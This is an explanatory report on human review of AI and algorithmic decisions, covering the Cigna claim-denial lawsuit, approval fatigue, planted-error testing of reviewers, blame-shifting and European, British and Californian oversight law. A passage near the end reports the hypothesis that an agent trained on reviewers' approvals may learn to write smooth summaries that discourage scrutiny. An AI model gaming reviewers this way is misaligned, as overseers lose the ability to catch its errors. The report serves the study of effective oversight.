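Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It argues that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they signed. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

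Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The company argued that it kept this promise because doctors used its algorithmic system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court found that the plain language of the plans doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the ...".

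But the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs also could not challenge PxDx because they couldn't rebut Cigna's evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through it.

At this stage, as Courthouse News explains, a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning witnesses, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

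When software uses a fixed list like Cigna's, doctors can check each rule once, and the software then applies it the same way to every claim. Cigna's defence relies partly on this, since it says its policies follow published medical evidence. An AI agent judges each case separately, so nobody can approve its decisions in advance by checking a list. Signing off on cases without reading them is therefore even less protection against an agent's mistakes than it was with PxDx.

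No public account of people rubber-stamping an AI agent's decisions seems to be as detailed as ProPublica's account of the practice at Cigna. The lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, because ProPublica needed internal spreadsheets and former employees to uncover the Cigna case.

### The doctor who read the files

A later investigation of Cigna, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), shows how an employer can penalise careful review. It describes Debby Day, who worked there as a medical director for more than fifteen years. Nurses prepared cases and recommended decisions, and Day decided those they wanted to deny or were unsure about. Her job was similar to reviewing an AI agent's drafts.

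Day read the records and found serious mistakes. One nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended against a neck scan when the injury was to the hip. In a third case, Cigna had refused to pay for a test because it wasn't necessary for a sexually transmitted disease, but the patient had toenail fungus.

Cigna assigned each kind of case a "handle time", such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The company said this was the average time its directors took, while Day said it was the maximum they were supposed to take. A monthly dashboard, which more than 70 doctors could see, gave each director a score. The journalists found a formula that reproduced 87% of the scores:

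score = cases completed × handle time ÷ hours worked

Under this formula, a doctor got no credit for catching an error, and the time spent finding it lowered the score. In October 2020, managers told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. A score of 70% allows about five minutes and 43 seconds for a case expected to take four minutes. Day said that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned directors' decisions, but that nobody would tell them.

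Cigna disputes this account and describes Day as a "disgruntled former employee". It said that it doesn't allow directors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations, that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and that it doesn't tie pay to handle times. It also argued that pressure to work fast couldn't encourage denials, because approving a claim is quicker than denying it. Another former medical director said that denying was quicker, because the nurse had already written the text of the denial.

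An AI agent can prepare a complete decision for every case, and accepting a prepared decision is usually quickest. A reviewer under time pressure will therefore tend to agree with the agent, whether it recommends paying or refusing.

### Approval fatigue

Repeated requests may wear down a reviewer's attention even when no manager is counting cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Users of Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent, accept 93% of its permission requests.

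The 93% approval rate is compatible with fatigue but doesn't prove it. If 93% of the requests were harmless, attentive users would have approved the same share. To demonstrate fatigue, researchers would have to show that people let through more bad requests after many prompts than after a few. Users didn't approve the other 7%, which suggests that at least some of them were reading the requests. These users were mostly writing software, so the rate could be quite different for representatives approving refunds.

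### Do experienced users stop supervising?

The strongest evidence against the idea that reviewers simply grow careless over time also comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

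Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they approve fewer individual steps and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

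This explanation is reasonable, but others also fit the figures. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, and so has less reason to interrupt. Some of the additional interruptions may therefore have replaced refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

Not every interruption is a sign of good supervision. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, but in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had all the help they needed. The study doesn't show what share of the agent's mistakes people caught. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users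 let the agent continue uninterrupted in more than 90% of turns.

A support desk can't simply copy this method. Programmers can test code and compare versions before releasing it, but a representative who interrupts an agent after it has sent a refund is too late. In a separate sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible, and its example was sending an email to a customer. Almost every support case ends with a message to a customer. Anthropic expects supervision to change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

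Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because these would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It sells agents, so it benefits if customers need fewer approvals. Still, its data are a good reason not to treat the number of manual approvals as a measure of supervision. Whether people catch more errors by watching than by approving is still unknown.

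### Approval rates

Reviewers' approval rate is the easiest measure to collect but one of the hardest to interpret. In each row of this table, the reviewer approves 990 of 1,000 outputs (99%).

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs | Rejected outputs | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Catches a fifth of errors | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Reads nothing and rejects ten at random | 50 | 10 | 49 or 50 |

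The first reviewer works with an excellent agent, and the others work with one that makes five times as many mistakes. A company that knows only the approval rate can't tell them apart.

Comparing representatives' rejection rates is more useful. Suppose five representatives receive cases at random from one queue, and four reject about 3% of them while the fifth rejects none. After 100 cases, this could be luck, since someone who normally rejects 3% would have about a 5% chance of rejecting none. After 500, luck is practically ruled out. The fifth representative may not be reading the cases, or may understand the returns policy differently, and a manager can find out by going through a few cases with them.

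A company can also test its reviewers against a known failure. If it learns that its agent quoted the wrong returns policy all Tuesday, it can check whether rejections rose that day. If they didn't, reviewers either missed the mistake or had no way to see it.

An approval rate is worse than useless as a target. Representatives who must reject at least 2% of refunds to prove they are paying attention will find 2% to reject, including some that customers are owed.

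### Review times

A short review can be a sign of expertise. Someone who has handled thousands of returns needs only a glance at a photo of a broken lamp, while a beginner may spend three minutes on the same photo and still make the wrong decision. A long review may just mean that the reviewer left the case open during a break.

Average review times are even harder to interpret because they hide how a reviewer divides time among cases. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each of 90 cases and five minutes on each of the other ten averages about 32 seconds per case, the same as one who spends 32 seconds on every case. The first reviewer may be wisely concentrating on the difficult cases or ignoring most of the queue.

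Review time is most useful for spotting decisions made too quickly for a real review. No doctor can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A company can time its best reviewers on cases that require them to open the order and the photo, then look into decisions that took much less time.

A company can also record whether reviewers opened the evidence. At Cigna, the unopened files are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the number of seconds spent on each case, provided the decisions depended on what was in those files. Cigna says they didn't, because the codes and the coverage policy were enough. A company therefore has to decide which evidence each kind of case requires before it uses such records. Even then, a record that a reviewer opened a file doesn't show that they understood it.

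### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that a company puts into a reviewer's queue to see whether they catch it. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, so nobody has to search the bag for it. The software also notifies the screener of a miss, and it records the result.

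To test its reviewers, a support desk could copy a closed refund case, change the order number or the amount, and return it to the queue with the payment blocked. This takes much less work than waiting for real mistakes. If 1% of an agent's outputs are faulty, a second reviewer would have to re-examine about 2,000 outputs to find 20 errors, and would probably miss some. Appeals are no substitute, because few customers appeal and those who were refunded too much have little reason to.

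Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors. The measured hit rate is 60%, but with so few errors, luck affects it a lot. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true hit rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 36% to 81%, so a colleague who catches 16 of 20 may be no better. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 50% to 70%.

A much smaller test can expose a reviewer who isn't reading. Someone with a true hit rate of 60% has only about a 1% chance of missing five planted errors in a row (0.4⁵). Five misses are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, if the errors were no harder than usual. To find out whether the reviewer is careless or lacks one of the five conditions, the company can give them similar cases with more time, or with the photo attached, and check whether they catch more errors.

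The company has to measure the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 planted errors and hold up every legitimate refund. To measure false alarms, it also has to check some of the rejected cases.

The choice of planted errors can change the result completely, as it did for the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. If a company plants only absurd mistakes, such as a $600 refund for a $60 lamp, it learns only how well reviewers catch those. Mistakes the agent has actually made are a better test, though they leave out any kind of error that nobody has discovered yet.

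Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may help people notice them. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% makes five mistakes in 5,000 outputs. If the company plants 20 more, the reviewer sees 25, five times as many. The measured hit rate may therefore be higher than in an ordinary week. This matters less if the company plants errors all the time, because reviewers then always work under the test conditions.

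### Gaming and surveillance

Reviewers who know that the company plants errors will look for signs of a test. A copied case may have an old date or a customer with no other orders, and reviewers may warn each other about it. Some will then catch the tests and miss the real mistakes. If they lose part of their bonus for missing a test, they may also reject every doubtful case and leave customers waiting for money they are owed.

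Managers can game the measure as well. A department that has to report a high hit rate to a client can plant errors that anyone would notice. The hit rate is more informative if someone outside the department chooses the errors and reports how hard they are to spot.

Planted errors may also feel like a trap, especially to workers whose calls and keystrokes the company already records. The British call centre workers in Pannini and Benassi's study were less hostile to AI scoring when they could easily challenge a score. Reviewers could reasonably ask for the same right, because a planted "error" is sometimes a defensible decision.

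Wide confidence intervals are another reason not to rank individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each receive 20 planted errors and together catch 120, the team's hit rate is 60%, with a confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. That is precise enough to show whether review on this desk works reasonably well. But 20 cases per person are far too few to identify the weakest reviewer reliably, and a manager who used them to cut someone's pay would often be punishing a reviewer who was just unlucky.

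## Who answers for a missed error, and what does the law require?

The company usually has to answer to the customer for an AI agent's mistake, but inside the company the blame can easily fall on the employee who approved it. European law makes companies, not reviewers, responsible for organising proper review, and a Dutch appeal court has refused to count a token check as a human decision. However, the strictest rules cover matters such as loans, jobs and medical care, and rarely apply to retail refunds.

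### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can be blamed for a failure over which they had little control. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology.

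One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

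Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they didn't design a control room that hid the water level or decide to keep the reactor running when the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks.

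Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known from the machine that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Elish expects blame to fall on operators mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. It also seems to matter whether the operator appeared able to prevent the harm.

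An approver on a support desk looks like someone who could have prevented the harm, because the approval card has a "reject" button. Suppose an AI agent refunds the wrong one of two identical orders, and the card shows the amount but not the order number. The log records which representative approved the refund, but not who left the order number off the card or which manager decided how many cards a representative should clear in an hour.

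Elish's cases show that blame can shift in this way, but not how often it does. They are famous accidents, and the article is about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, rather than who is legally liable.

### The reverse centaur

In writing about automation, a "centaur" is a person who gets help from a machine. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who has to assist a dominant machine, according to the description of his book in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026). One example is a programmer who must review impossible amounts of AI output.

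Doctorow had already made the argument about blame in his column, Pluralistic, using the example of a freelance writer who produced a long summer reading guide with AI. The assignment would once have occupied dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers, so the freelancer could not check it properly. Doctorow calls him an "accountability sink", a term from the writer Dan Davies, and says he was "being paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes". Blodgett (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur*, quotes Doctorow on a radiologist in the same position, who signs the diagnosis and is therefore at fault if the AI misses a tumour.

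Elish allows that a system may shift blame by accident, while Doctorow treats taking the blame as the real purpose of some jobs. The reading guide is good evidence of an impossible workload but not of what the employer intended. A company may honestly believe when it hires a reviewer that one person can check everything. The employer's intent might matter to a court, but it makes little difference to a reviewer disciplined for missing an error they had no time to find.

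### Someone to appeal to

There are good reasons to keep a named person responsible. Elish concedes that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. A person can also listen to a complaint. If a bank refuses a loan because its software has mixed up two customers with the same name, the applicant needs someone who can understand the explanation and has the power to change the decision.

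A reviewer can also find a mistake more easily on appeal than in a queue of routine approvals. The customer has already flagged the case as possibly wrong and may bring evidence that the agent never had. Errors will therefore be much more common among appeals than among all cases, which makes them easier to notice. But few customers may appeal, as Cigna expected with its automated denials.

This is a better argument for people who hear appeals than for people who approve everything in advance. It also doesn't require the employee to bear the cost of a mistake. In many countries, an employer is liable to customers for mistakes its employees make at work. A company can't easily blame its software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that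 the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The customer can therefore have both a person to appeal to and a company that pays, without the company punishing whoever clicked "approve".

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring such oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they assumed people can oversee algorithms. Most of the research suggests that people can't do so reliably. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Explanations of the algorithm's output can also increase trust in wrong answers.

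A rule that requires oversight gives false reassurance if the oversight doesn't work. An agency can adopt a tool that nobody would trust to decide alone, on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. It can then praise the tool when things go well and blame the person when they don't. Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed the investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but its leaders had chosen the system.

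Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that regulators assume human oversight doesn't work unless the agency proposing it has evidence that it does. The agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and test whether people can oversee it. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, then with the staff who would do the job, and monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. None of the policies Green studied required tests of people and algorithms together before launch.

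The best answer to Green is that a law can require effective oversight, not just a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes this point about European law. Someone who monitors a system and can actually intervene may protect people better than someone who approves every decision without examining it. Some review tasks are also easier than those in Green's evidence. A representative can check a refund against the order, but a judge has no way to check a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime.

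This answer works only if somebody tests whether the oversight is effective, so it leads back to Green's burden of proof. It also doesn't resolve the objection that even a perfect reviewer can't make an unfair policy fair. If a company's rules cheat customers out of refunds, a careful reviewer will only apply those rules more accurately.

Green's proposal is for governments, and a public vote on every shop's refund software would be absurd. But Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone when the decision needs little discretion and tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. Many small refunds meet both conditions. Green also warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

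### When does a decision count as human in Europe?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

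Such decisions are prohibited unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company can avoid these restrictions if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The GDPR doesn't define meaningful involvement, but guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Green also cites guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often, although a high approval rate may only mean that the software is accurate.

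The case before the CJEU concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but called the details of the calculation a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

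The ruling suggests that an AI agent's recommendation could count as the decision even when an employee signs it. How far this applies within one company is uncertain, because the judges were worried about a gap in protection between two companies. A bank that runs its own agent can be made to explain both the recommendation and the refusal.

The clearest ruling on token reviewers concerns Uber drivers. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income, and they demanded to know how it had decided. Uber said that a specialist team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The first court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

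The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from the EU agency Eurofound, gives the same account. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the relevant information. Three of the four drivers won their requests for it, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

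The court ruled on the facts of these cases and left open whether two reviewers could be enough in others. But a company can't assume that adding a second signature means a human has made the decision.

Article 22 also gives companies an incentive to overstate human review, because the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply only when software alone made the decision. If a company passes off a rubber stamp as meaningful review, the customer loses those rights without getting a real review. A customer may therefore be better off with an openly automated decision and a real appeal.

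### What the EU's AI Act asks of employers

The AI Act goes further than Article 22, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides oversight between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. On a support desk, the deployer would usually be the employer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

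- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it.

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that the right form of oversight for an AI agent may differ from one action to the next, and that no existing software for controlling agents can choose the form as the law requires. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a degree of control over agents that is hard to achieve in practice. For example, a stop button is little use to a supervisor who discovers a problem after the agent has sent 200 letters.

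Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A real review requires time as well as competence and authority, but the Act doesn't set a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

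Most routine customer service will remain outside the high-risk category even then. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The list also includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but doesn't mention claims handling. It covers software that evaluates workers' performance, so an AI system that scores a representative's calls may be high-risk while the AI agent whose refunds the same representative approves is not.

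One duty already covers ordinary support desks. Every company that uses AI must take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", taking account of their experience and the people the AI affects. The Digital Omnibus softened this rule, so employers no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. A short course might satisfy the rule, even if reviewers still missed most errors.

### Britain and California

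The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Companies may generally make such decisions, even significant ones, if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

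A British lender has less reason than an EU one to employ people as token approvers, because it can openly automate refusals and assign its staff to appeals. The risk is that staff then review the appeals only as a formality.

California takes nearly the opposite approach to medical care. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. These requirements make it harder to defend a reviewer who signs off without opening the file. Insurers may still let software approve care, because the restriction applies only to decisions against the patient.

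### One worker, 1,200 approvals a day

A worker who approves 1,200 agent decisions in six hours has 18 seconds for each. Whether that pace is lawful depends mostly on what the decisions are about.

| What the worker approves | Is a quick approval enough? |
|---|---|
| Small refunds in the EU | Usually, because neither Article 22 nor the high-risk rules normally require human review |
| Loan refusals in the EU | Probably not, if a proper look at the file takes longer |
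| Loan refusals in the UK | Probably not as human involvement, but the lender may automate the decision with safeguards |
| Refusals of medical care in California | No, if the clinician can't consider the patient's history |

The law hardly regulates the refund approvals. Wrongly refusing a $60 refund may break consumer law or the shop's own terms, but it is unlikely to affect anyone as significantly as refusing a loan. The shop could legally drop the approvals, so the 18 seconds matter for quality and fairness to the worker rather than legal compliance.

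The EU bank has a harder problem. If the 1,200 approvals are a formality, its refusals count as solely automated, and it needs one of the three exceptions. If it relies on the loan contract or on consent, it must also give applicants a way to reach a person who can change the result. From December 2027, it will also have to meet the AI Act's duties, because credit assessment is on the high-risk list. As the Uber case showed, hiring a second person to approve the same 1,200 cases at the same speed would not help much.

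The Californian insurer would need far more staff. If a clinician takes five minutes to read a file and decide, 1,200 refusals take 100 hours, or about 17 clinicians working six hours each. The insurer could reduce that number by letting software approve the clear cases, so that clinicians review only the cases that might be refused.

The GDPR and the AI Act place their duties and penalties on the company, not on an ordinary employee who misses an error. But neither law expressly prevents an employer from disciplining a reviewer for missing an error in an 18-second review. That protection has to come from employment law, a union agreement or the company's own rules. A doctor is more exposed, since a patient may be able to sue for malpractice and a licensing board can investigate.

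## What job design keeps review effective?

The evidence is stronger for giving people less to review than for any technique to help them review well. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, software chose which scans needed a second reader, and radiologists found more cancers with 44% less reading. Prompts that make people think before they accept an AI's answer helped in one experiment, but people still accepted wrong answers they would probably have avoided without the AI. Clearer screens have saved time without clearly improving accuracy. Breaks, rotation and practice without AI are sensible ideas with almost no evidence from people who supervise AI agents.

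### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They say that someone who accepts an agent's work all day gets less practice at the underlying job, loses track of what the agent is doing and gets used to agreeing with it.

They also add a step to Bainbridge's argument. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, an agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less likely to open the file. They warn that this could happen but don't document a case of it.

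Their paper argues for a position but doesn't test it. Much of its evidence on lost skills comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than from staff who reviewed an agent's output for months. The evidence from the colonoscopy studies and from support representatives who learned from an AI tool is more mixed. It would be safer to say only that oversight can make overseers less capable.

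The paper is more useful as a list of remedies, which it sorts into six groups:

- Strategic friction makes reviewers do some thinking before they can approve, for example by recording their own answer first.
- Decision design saves people's attention for decisions that need it, through limits on what the agent may do alone, automatic checks, and review of related actions together.
- Behavioural monitoring tests whether review still works, for example with planted errors.
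- Training and exercises include regular work without AI and practice at spotting an agent's typical mistakes.
- Workload and scheduling covers breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts.
- Role design gives review to people who know the work, gain nothing from approving and lose nothing by rejecting.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining these measures, partly because a break or a planted error still works when a reviewer's judgement has slipped. They concede that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to rate staff.

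They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This objection deserves more weight than they give it, because experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps but interrupt more often. That looks like some adaptation, at least among programmers who can choose how to work.

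Better tools and explanations may only partly solve the problem of ineffective review. People rarely read explanations closely, and a clearer screen doesn't make reviewers less tired in their fourth hour of approvals.

Others expect well-trained agents to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' ratings won't produce them because people prefer fluent, agreeable answers. That reply is incomplete for a support desk, because routine review stops being worthwhile before agents are perfect, once their errors cost less than looking for them.

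### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records a decision before seeing the agent's can't simply default to it. For example, when reviewing a refund request, the reviewer opens the photo and the order, enters "refund $60", and only then sees what the agent proposed. The company also gets a record of how often the two disagree.

Researchers have tested this on AI advice, though not on agents. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer the question, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive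 forcing functions. The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove.

| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI suggestion behind an obstacle | 27% | 57% |

The obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three obstacles had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait.

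Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who faced an obstacle did slightly worse, at about 67% compared with 72%. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, and only 1% of an agent's outputs are wrong, the obstacle would cause far more wrong decisions on the other 99% than it would prevent on the 1%.

Participants also found the obstacles more complex. The less people liked and trusted the system they had used, the better they did on the questions the AI got wrong. An employer who chooses the review tool its staff prefer could therefore choose the one with which they miss more errors. The obstacles helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped people who don't.

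The main drawback is time, because a reviewer who works out the answer first has done most of the case by hand. If that takes five minutes per claim, 240 claims would take 20 hours and 12 would take one hour, so the measure suits a sample or a few high-stakes decisions.

Asking reviewers a question about the agent's plan takes less time, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and then a draft. Three of the five plans contained a mistake. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and the rest got no prompt.

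People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those prompted to consider changes, but neither group differed clearly from people without a prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group without a prompt, the reverse of the raw results. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's summary, which describes the assumptions prompt as the most effective at reducing overreliance. Participants who had to do both exercises rated them as more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, but their results were no better. A company that adds a question to every approval card shouldn't assume that the question works, even if reviewers say it does.

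### Clearer screens and earlier checks

Two experiments tested remedies on people supervising AI agents, though neither involved frontline staff. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the review screen for an agent that works in a web browser. The existing screen showed a long log of steps with summaries and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company tried the existing screen on several tasks, such as comparing annual aquarium passes with day tickets. Ten of the 12 finished attempts at the aquarium task gave the wrong answer.

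The new screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked them to the evidence. Twelve people used both screens to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new screen and 35 of 48 with the old one. They took an average of 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer with the new screen and 271 seconds with the old. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new screen, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect this was because of the green ticks, which appeared beside each requirement that the agent assessed as met.

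The experiment had too few participants to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but it is still a good reason not to put "damage confirmed" and a tick on an approval card. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes showing system-level evidence, such as screenshots or a short replay, because the agent's own report may be inaccurate. On a refund card, that evidence would be the customer's photo and the shop's order record.

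Evidence helps a reviewer only if it could reveal the error. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest helping people recognise when their evidence can't support their conclusion. A card could note, for example, that an order confirmation proves what the customer bought but not what arrived. Nobody seems to have tested such notes on reviewers.

There is better evidence on when to check, at least for saving time. Most agents ask for confirmation only when they have finished, so an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find and correct an error and redo the later steps. Forty-eight people then supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, sometimes with checks along the way and sometimes with one check at the end. Intermediate checks cut completion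 time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

People liked this measure, presumably because it saved them work. But the main result is about time, and is little evidence of whether people missed fewer errors. A refund involves few steps, so a check is most useful just before the agent sends money or writes to the customer.

### Choosing cases by risk

The strongest trial of any remedy comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software marked suspicious areas and used a risk score to assign each scan to one or two radiologists, according to Lund University. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that low- and intermediate-risk scans went to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans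 went to a single radiologist.

The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that the arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with no significant rise in false positives and 44.2% less reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that cancers appearing between screening rounds, which can include those a single reader missed, were 12% less common with the software, a difference that could be due to chance.

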